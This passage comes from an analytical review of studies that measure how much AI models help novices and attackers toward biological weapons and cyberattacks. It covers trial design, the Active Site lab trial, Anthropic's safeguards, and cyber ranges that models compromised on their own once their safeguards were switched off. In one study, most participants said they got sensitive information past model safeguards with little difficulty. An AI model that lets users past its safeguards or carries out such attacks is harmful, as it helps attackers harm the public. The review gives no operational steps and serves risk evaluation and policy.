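Models also change during a study or soon after it. Developers update them without notice, and one interviewee reported that the same model had begun to refuse more requests while researchers were still designing the study. Unless the developer lets researchers keep a fixed version, an update during the study means the treatment group is no longer testing a single version of the model. Four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial. That trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some leading biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year.

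In the METR post, the organiser proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick benchmarks are reliable. Companies would still test each new model with the benchmarks alone. According to the post, this works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. A developer cannot do that with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

### Finding people who will work without AI

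As AI becomes part of ordinary work, control groups are getting harder to recruit. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, has had this problem in its studies of experienced software developers. The developers list jobs they intend to do, and each job is randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. This design compares each developer's work with and without AI, and no one has to do the same job twice.

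In a METR study from the first half of 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a new study in August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the first study, and they took an estimated 18% less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result is statistically significant. METR still thinks AI probably sped the developers up, and by more than these estimates suggest.

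The developers and jobs with the most to gain from AI were missing from the study. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also deterred some. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out jobs they did not want to do without AI. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the jobs randomly assigned to be done without it.

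Setting everyone the same task, as most misuse trials do, stops participants from withholding tasks from the study, but researchers still need volunteers willing to go without AI. Those who agree may be unusual, and they may also have lost some of the searching and reading habits people had in 2023. A weaker control group would make AI look more helpful than it is, while the absence of keen users would make it look less helpful. For a rule that uses a pre-AI baseline, this is a practical reason to measure now what people can do without AI, and to keep the results, while suitable participants can still be found.

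### The 2026 guidelines and the case for description

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes common standards for such studies. Its five principles are that researchers should measure the ability they claim to measure, make sure that AI caused the difference, state to whom the result applies, use enough data to support the conclusion, and publish enough for others to check the work. The 33 guidelines under these principles include publishing the study plan before starting, choosing one main outcome in advance, recording the exact version of the model, and disclosing any support from the company whose product is being tested.

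The strictest guideline sets the significance level for new claims about the effects of AI at 0.5% instead of the usual 5%, because early studies set precedents and false alarms are harmful. In the clock trial, this would raise the number of people needed in each group from 430 to about 730. The authors have not yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, and some of the advice is hard to apply to studies of weapons. For example, they ask researchers to publish their data and materials, which a biosecurity study often cannot do safely. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving fuller reports to a vetted audience.

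The guidelines also prefer the neutral term "treatment effect" to "uplift" as a main label, because "uplift" assumes that AI helps. Access to AI may improve people's work, leave it unchanged or make it worse, and a researcher who expects improvement may design and report the study accordingly. METR's early 2025 result, in which developers were slower with AI, shows that the concern is reasonable. The word is less of a problem in debates about misuse, where the policy question is whether AI makes attackers more capable, as long as everyone accepts that it may have no effect or make them less capable.

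Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, gave almost the opposite advice about statistics after a pilot study. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a harmless three-day biology task. Five used the internet alone, and five also had ChatGPT o1. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four.

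These numbers are far too small to show an effect. If four of ten people are going to succeed whatever they use, randomly dividing the ten into two groups of five splits those four three to one or more unevenly about half the time. Staff also helped participants who were stuck, so the results do not show what either group could have done alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that the study lacked statistical power, but they argue that seeking power "does not make sense for uplift studies" in general, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, success is too hard to measure, and regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather divide a task into stages, record the mistakes people make at each stage, and give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the counts. Their own observations revealed two problems that a table of passes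 and failures would not have shown. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model that could see and speak often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. That problem seemed to go away with o1, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because the guidelines also ask for chat logs, recordings and interviews, and advise readers to treat statistical evidence as a matter of degree. They do disagree about whether a study can do without statistics, and there the guidelines have the better argument. Studies recruit many people and assign them at random because people vary. Detailed notes on ten people can show how AI helped or misled someone, but not whether it made success more likely. The claim that nobody needed a yes-or-no answer was not quite right either, because by December 2025 OpenAI and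 Anthropic had both tied safeguards to capability thresholds, which a model either reaches or does not.

Romero-Severson and colleagues' own rule of thumb for study size is another sign that numbers are hard to avoid. For a dedicated attacker with a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group, to catch a success that happens about 1% of the time. With 100 people, there is still a 37% chance of seeing no such success.

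Description is still the sensible aim for a first pilot, and its findings may stay useful for longer. A success rate measured with a 2025 model is soon out of date, but researchers can use a record of where beginners get stuck to decide what to test in later models. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose turning such sticking points into benchmarks, although they would identify them through large, rigorous studies with more participants than a pilot has.

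### From uplift to risk

Even a flawless trial measures only what people can do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, where Murray also works, treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. The model must also include the number of attempts, the harm per success and the response of defenders.

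Stronger defences can cancel uplift. Suppose there are 1,000 attempted frauds a year, 10% of which would succeed without the banks' checks, and the checks stop 90% of those. Ten frauds succeed. If AI doubles the success rate without checks to 20%, and the banks improve their checks to stop 95%, ten frauds still succeed. The risk ratio in a trial would be 2, but the marginal risk would be zero. If the banks didn't improve their checks, 20 frauds would succeed.

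Uplift on one step of a task may also carry over only partly to the whole task. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people pass the first step without AI, and 50 of those 100 pass the second. With AI, 200 people pass the first step, but the extra 100 are weaker and only 10 of them pass the second. The number who finish rises by 20%, from 50 to 60, although the number who pass the first step doubles. Touzet and colleagues warn that published estimates tend to overlook such links between steps.

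Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and estimate the risk with little or no AI. Experts then judge how a given benchmark score would change each factor in that estimate, giving a range as well as a best guess. A computer draws a value for each factor from its range, combines them, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The aim is a statement such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year".

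The method's weak point is that experts must estimate how a benchmark score translates into a change in real attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method, notes that controlled uplift studies would ideally measure this change directly. But those studies can test only existing models, whereas experts can also estimate the effect of scores that no model has yet reached. Suitable experts were so scarce that people estimated AI's effect for only one of the risk models, and language models simulated experts for the others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes the field as still resting on a small number of publications.

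A figure in dollars can therefore look far more precise than the judgements behind it. But, as Murray and colleagues point out, it is easier to check than a phrase such as "significant uplift". If a risk model predicts that AI will multiply the damage by ten, and yearly losses hardly change, the model clearly needs correcting.

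## Bioweapons: controlled trials with novices

Models of fraud can be checked against yearly losses, but biological attacks are too rare for this. Evidence on what AI adds therefore comes mainly from experiments, most of which have tested novices. Untrained people far outnumber trained biologists, so a tool that made novices competent would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack.

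### The studies of early 2024

Two organisations published experiments in January 2024. One was the research institute RAND, where *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported on teams that played the part of attackers. According to Walsh (2024) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, 15 teams of three each had to plan an attack in one of four scenarios. Every team could use the internet, and in each scenario one team also had a chatbot and another had a different chatbot. RAND concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

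With just four teams using each chatbot, the study could have detected only a very large effect. Walsh also thought that, because the teams only wrote plans, RAND may have overstated its result when it announced that language models do not increase the risk from non-state attackers.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger study of individuals: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group could also use GPT-4. Participants completed five written tasks, and specialists who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of 10.

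With GPT-4, the biologists' average accuracy score was 0.88 points higher and the students' was 0.25 points higher. Their completeness scores were 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant, and GPT-4 did not save either group any time. OpenAI described the result as at most a mild uplift and said it did not know how large a gain would matter in practice.

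The biologists' larger gain is hard to interpret because only they had a research version of GPT-4 that answered questions the public version would refuse. Each comparison also had only about 25 people in each group. The safest reading of both studies is that the chatbots of 2023 did not greatly improve people's ability to write plans. Neither study tested whether anyone could carry out a plan.

### Anthropic's planning trial and its safeguards

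Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes two experiments the company ran. In 2024 it gave eight people basic laboratory tasks, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people without AI. Anthropic cautiously concluded that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people assumed.

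In the later experiment, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants who used the Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors. Each group had only eight to ten people, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven AI developers. The participants were contractors from two recruitment firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the other six developers, including OpenAI, so it evidently did not count the GPT-4 study.

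Anthropic attributes the contrast with RAND's result to better models. That is probably the main reason, though the two experiments also differed in participants, tasks and scoring. The company calls written plans imperfect proxies because they leave out manual skill, access to materials and an attacker's persistence.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Anthropic's policy at the time required the stricter level if a model reached a danger threshold, or if the company could not yet show that the model was far enough below one. The policy also allowed Anthropic to apply a higher level than it was sure the model needed.

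The new measures included automatic filters that check requests and answers in real time, rewards for people who report ways around those filters, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The filters target a narrow class of help with weapons, defined as help that adds to what is possible without large language models, so Anthropic used a pre-AI baseline here.

This decision was precautionary and rested on thin evidence, namely a small trial of written plans, high scores on knowledge tests and the company's own uncertainty. But it would have done fairly little harm if it was wrong. The filters needed moderate extra computing power and blocked some legitimate questions, and Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

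Anthropic also helped pay, through the Frontier Model Forum, for a better test: a much larger trial in a real laboratory. Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, co-sponsored it.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial from late June to late August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial was larger and longer than any earlier trial of AI and novices in a biology laboratory.

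The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study.

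Participants worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence, with harmless substitutes for anything dangerous. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using chatbots, but none in laboratory technique. They could try each task as often as they liked.

The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and discussion forums, but could not post questions. The researchers blocked AI tools on the internet group's devices and blocked messaging services for everyone. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, and leaving them out did not change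 the conclusions. The staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

The trial's prespecified main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so AI could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

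### Signs of a modest benefit

With only nine successes, the main comparison contains little information, so Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval, the range in which the true value lies with 95% probability if the model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps.

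The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that successes were rare, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. It also looks at each task separately, whereas an attacker would have to complete all of them.

Other results point the same way. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller stages, and the AI group did better at 21 of them. In the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%), but this was one of many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

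Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, AI users came to think that AI was helping them less, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. In the one task with enough successes to analyse, people who used AI heavily did no better than those who used it lightly.

### How the trial lost its power

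Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. They planned for about 75 people in each group, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect they assumed. In a separate study, subject experts and experienced forecasters also predicted the result.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed by the planners | 18.8% | 40.4% |
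| Predicted by experts and forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so doubling the odds raises a 6.6% success rate to about 12%. Even if AI had nearly doubled the number of successful novices, the trial would probably not have detected it.

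The trial can still rule out larger effects. By a rough calculation from the published counts, the difference in success rates lies between about ten percentage points in favour of the internet group and seven in favour of the AI group. Righetti, one of the two senior researchers on the trial, had earlier modelled the deaths that might follow if AI raised the success rate of science graduates by ten points. The AI of mid-2025 did not raise these participants' success rate by that much. But Righetti's model was about graduates, who start with more skill and might benefit more from the same advice. A rise of seven points would also be alarming.

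The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, since participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one project. It was also harder in some ways, since they could not study at home or ask a friend and had to stop after eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the three companies that made the models, also helped fund the trial. It and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, and the researchers consulted them about the design but gave them no control over it. Preregistration and blind assessment are good protection against a biased result.

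### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month as the Active Site results, reached a much more alarming conclusion. Researchers from Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave novices problems to solve on a computer ("in silico"). "Dual-use" means that the same knowledge can serve medicine or weapons.

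| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 153, mostly undergraduates | 57, of whom 10 had no science background and 47 had science and programming skills |
| Work | physical laboratory tasks over eight weeks | eight sets of questions and design problems, taking up to 13 hours for the longest |
| Allocation to AI | random | random for the 47; the 10 alternated between working with and without AI |
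| Main measure | completing three core tasks | accuracy of answers |
| Result | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without | 4.16 times as accurate with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |

The main explanation for the contrast is the difference in tasks. A chatbot can answer a question by itself, so the user only has to copy out the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. In the laboratory, a participant who received perfect advice still had to carry it out. Better models cannot explain the contrast, because both sets of participants used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

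The two measures also differ in sensitivity. Accuracy over many questions reflects every small gain, but nearly everyone fails when success means finishing three linked tasks. When Hong and colleagues looked at partial progress, they too found that AI helped.

The gain may also be smaller than the figure of 4.16 suggests. Zhang and colleagues report that the greatest improvement on any single set of questions was about fourfold, and an average of ratios cannot be higher than the largest one, so the overall figure may be an odds ratio. In that case, a novice who got 30% of answers right without AI would get about 64% right with it, a little over twice as many. That would still be a large gain, but much closer to the upper end of the range consistent with the laboratory trial.

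The samples were small. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, so even a large number of answers reflects the habits of ten individuals. Most of the other 47 did one long task each and stayed in a single group, which leaves perhaps a dozen people for each combination of task and condition. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them, which ordinary novices lack. A few found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting answers to one set early.

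For a demanding design problem, however, the researchers gave participants the published paper it was based on, which probably made AI look less useful than it would have been to someone starting from nothing.

Zhang and colleagues also report that novices with AI beat experts on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues, while the novices had ample time. This shows that AI can help a novice with ample time match an expert with limited time on a written test, but it is weaker evidence about the expert's advantage in laboratory work. Written tests have also become less useful for comparing models, because models have quickly approached perfect scores on most of the published multiple-choice tests, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

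Nearly 90% of participants in Zhang and colleagues' study reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. Filters have changed since then, but the finding matters for any estimate that assumes a closed model's protections worked in 2025.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, compares the two studies and concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That fits the main results, but some of the lab participants' worst problems arose while they were still working at a computer.

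### Wrong advice as a cause of failure

In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of the Active Site data. They reviewed the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task in which participants made a set of choices at a computer before doing the physical work.

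Those choices had looked easy in the original results, where 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who asked for materials had asked for the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) went on to succeed, so the physical work seemed to be the main obstacle.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and four more used a wrong method. The other 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Wrong advice from the models was one reason for the bad plans.

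If the other 31 had also had a workable plan and had done as well at the bench, about 25 people would have succeeded instead of 12. That figure is optimistic, because people who chose badly may also have been clumsier or less careful, and Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as the upper limit of the rate. The internet group also had to make these choices without expert help, so not all of the gain from better plans would count as uplift. Still, the calculation shows how much the size of the apparent barrier depended on which failures the researchers counted as physical.

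Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of the damaging mistakes and cope much better with badly written questions. The second improvement may matter more for novices, who often do not know what to ask. But these findings are about the advice models give, and nobody can say how many more novices would succeed until they use that advice in a laboratory.

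### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reassuring interpretation of the Active Site trial relies on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The best historical case for it comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which argues that government weapons programmes with money, equipment and trained scientists struggled because such knowledge passes slowly between people and gets lost when teams break up. On this reasoning, a student with a chatbot should struggle more.

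In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio (2026) reply that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They say that simple manual techniques take days to learn with a supervisor and weeks without one, that learning to follow a routine procedure from start to finish takes weeks to months, and that learning to diagnose a failure nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think biosecurity specialists have relied too much on simple inexperience as a barrier. They point out that American universities awarded some 131,500 degrees in biology and related sciences in 2022, and that amateurs have learned the basic skills at home.

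But students who earn those degrees have teachers, and a lone attacker would not. The argument also depends on how much expert judgement a harmful project would require. Jia and colleagues think the simplest route needs only basic skills, but other specialists disagree.

In the trial, individual skills were easier to learn than sceptics of amateur biology expected. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher in the easiest core task, which the planners had expected to depend on personal instruction. Anthropic's eight-person pilot had suggested the same thing. But doing several things correctly in a row was harder than the planners expected. Only nine of 153 people completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts.

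An AI model that can explain from a photograph what went wrong supplies some of the judgement that Jia and colleagues call the real barrier. It cannot provide manual skill, though videos and practice already help with that.

Nelly Mak of SecureBio co-wrote both the new analysis and the essay, and SecureBio also took part in the computer-based study. Much of the published case that the barrier is lower than it looks therefore comes from one organisation whose purpose is to reduce biological risks. This is a good reason for an independent group to repeat the work, but it doesn't justify dismissing the counts, which anyone with access to the notebooks could check.

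### Tests of 2026 models

No published laboratory trial appears to have given novices the models of 2026. The newest human trials that developers have described involve trained people and written work. In April 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. It asked biologists with doctorates to construct attack scenarios on paper, and measured uplift against the tools available in 2023. Neither the participants nor the model working alone produced a plan without critical shortcomings, while experts consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic concluded that the model greatly increased people's existing abilities but did not replace a leading specialist.

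Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but it applied strong filters anyway. With the model's successor, Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stopped trying to decide and treated the model as having that ability. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold for novel weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than before. It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

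Another novice trial would be less useful to Anthropic because the company already assumes its models can help beginners. It would learn little about which safeguards to apply from a study that costs nearly $2 million. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026 ("CB" stands for chemical and biological), notes that the company's tests now focus on whether a model can substitute for expert researchers or speed them up. The reviewers urged Anthropic to expand the evaluations that involve people and to let third parties do independent assessments.

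Legislators and open-weight developers would learn a great deal from another novice trial. The only large one tested models that are now more than a year old, and the people who reanalysed it think the answer may have changed. In OpenAI's study, trained biologists gained more from AI than students did, though the biologists used a less restricted model. Nobody seems to have published a trial of how much AI helps trained biologists in a laboratory.

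### What AI-specific rules add to the existing law

International and US law already forbid biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling them, and a 2004 resolution of the UN Security Council requires every country to prohibit individuals and groups from doing so. In the United States, a 1989 statute makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological agent for use as a weapon, with penalties up to life imprisonment. Attempts and threats are crimes too. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government and put staff through background checks.

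These laws apply before anyone is hurt. The police can arrest someone for preparing a weapon, and controls on materials can stop the preparation. The case that existing law is enough is therefore stronger here than critics sometimes allow. American law even makes it a crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction with the intention that it be used for violence. But because the offence requires that intention, an AI developer whose chatbot unintentionally gives the same lesson to thousands of people does not commit it.

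AI-specific rules can fill that gap with duties that do not depend on intention. A government can require a developer to test a model for dangerous biological abilities, filter its answers and report suspicious use. Reports also help the police enforce existing criminal laws, because someone who plans alone may leave no trace except in the chatbot company's records.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). In two of them, researchers had sought help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more harmful in order to study them. Anthropic did not treat the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It linked them to states of concern that regularly evade its access controls,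 and acknowledged that intent is hard to determine. The people it caught were apparently trained and had institutions behind them, so we can learn little from the novice trials about how much AI helps people like that.

Uplift studies have influenced the debate over AI law more than the law itself. The EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025, while the Active Site trial was still running. The main published evidence from human trials then consisted of the two 2024 studies, which had found no significant effect, and Anthropic's small planning trial. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, about five weeks after the Active Site trial's last session and nearly five months before its results appeared. Neither set of rules requires a measured uplift result before its duties apply. SB 53 uses uplift evidence only indirectly, by requiring each large developer to follow its own safety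 framework, and some of those frameworks rely on human trials.

The arguments for going further in 2026 have rested mostly on other evidence. Bettelheim and Owens report growing calls for the US government to review powerful new models itself, in place of voluntary consultations between companies and officials. They cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. Because the question combined the present with the near future, the figure does not show how many thought AI had already increased the risk. The survey also collected opinions and did not measure what anyone can do with a chatbot.

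Taken by itself, the Active Site result is a reason not to treat mid-2025 models as a proven way for beginners to make weapons, and so not to ban them on that ground. It is a much weaker reason not to require testing, because the result itself came from a test and its main flaw is now its age.

After measuring the risk, RAND recommended nine defensive measures in an August 2026 report, which Owens (2026) describes in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. Some concern AI companies or restrict access to the most sensitive biological data, while others disrupt access to materials, detect misuse or prepare the health system for an outbreak. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI's abilities in biology were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Controls on materials need not wait until those thresholds are crossed,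 because they can stop an attacker whether the advice came from a chatbot, a textbook or an accomplice.

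## Cyberattacks: test ranges, human trials and incidents

Cyberattacks, unlike biological attacks, happen every day, and attackers already have good software. Automated tools have found bugs in programs for decades, and criminals can download the same free kits that security staff use to test a company's defences against known attacks. A study that compared a hacker using AI with one who had only a search engine would therefore overstate what AI adds.

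### The low rating of 2024

Kapoor and colleagues had this software in mind when they rated open-weight models a low marginal risk in automated vulnerability detection, the search for flaws in software. They knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models for it. Sellers on criminal forums advertised such tools, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. A software maker can also run a bug finder first and fix what it finds, and many companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Kapoor and colleagues did not think closed models were clearly safer, because a developer that monitors its users still has to tell a security team's request from a criminal's identical one.

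Kapoor and colleagues stated that their rating assumed that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The rating covered only the search for flaws. Turning a flaw into a working attack is a separate skill, and they complained that people who discuss AI and hacking often lump different threats together.

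### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, the company gave it only to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. The first was a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, none of which any model had solved before April 2025. The second was a cyber range, a simulated company network on which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI divides this attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it,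 succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The range was easier than most real targets. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending the network, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once it had access to their networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

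In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure whether a model can build a working attack on a known flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI found much weaker evidence of a jump in finding flaws. No good benchmark for that skill existed, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations had made public. The count was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and a company that suddenly spends far more on searching will find more flaws even with an older model. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited free software project, had reportedly run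 several AI scanners on it before they tried Mythos Preview. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found flaws any better than the earlier tools.

The curl comparison uses a post-AI baseline, since the earlier tools included AI. It shows that this model added little to those tools on one well-searched program, but not how much AI as a whole had added since 2024. Most software has been searched far less than curl, so it has more flaws left to find.

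Epoch AI's review does not overturn the 2024 rating, because that rating concerned open models and finding flaws, while the clear jump was in a closed model's ability to build attacks. But the review undermines the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would hold. Epoch AI thinks that if such abilities became widely available, software makers and users would have to patch much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

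### The hardest range

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. On 1 December 2026 AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had compromised it without human help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

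Three conditions limit the result. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the test shows what an attacker could do after getting past them, or with an equally capable open-weight model. No security team was watching the network. At a company with good monitoring, staff might notice an intruder and cut off its access within five hours, but many smaller firms have nobody watching at night. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models extra access at the start, so it is hard to say how they would do from outside the network.

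GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, but the larger uncertainty is that all 12 attempts took place on one network. Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra on a wider range of targets. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware.

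| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The gains are large but far short of a rise from 0% to 100%. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels are only a rough guide to how well a model will do. The zeros in the last row show that in autumn 2026 there were still targets that neither model could break.

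### When no person is in the test

A test range has no human participants, so it cannot measure how much uplift AI gives human attackers. It measures whether AI can replace a skilled attacker.

Suppose skilled intruders break into a certain kind of network 60% of the time, with or without AI. A trial with skilled intruders would find a risk ratio of 1. But if a model working alone also succeeds 60% of the time, at $168 an attempt, then unskilled people can attack too, and skilled intruders can attack many networks at once. In the formula for expected harm, the number of attempts rises while the chance of success stays the same.

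The formula also shows what a test range leaves out. An attacker still has to choose a victim, gain initial access, make money from the break-in and avoid arrest. Someone who cannot do those things gains less from a capable model than the range result suggests.

### Hacking competitions

Several studies published in 2026 examined people who hack with AI, mostly at capture-the-flag contests. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from Hack The Box, a company that runs such contests and sells training. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) covers a contest at a US university. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses an international student competition, and *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) follows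 a single beginner for almost a year.

| Source | Sample | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
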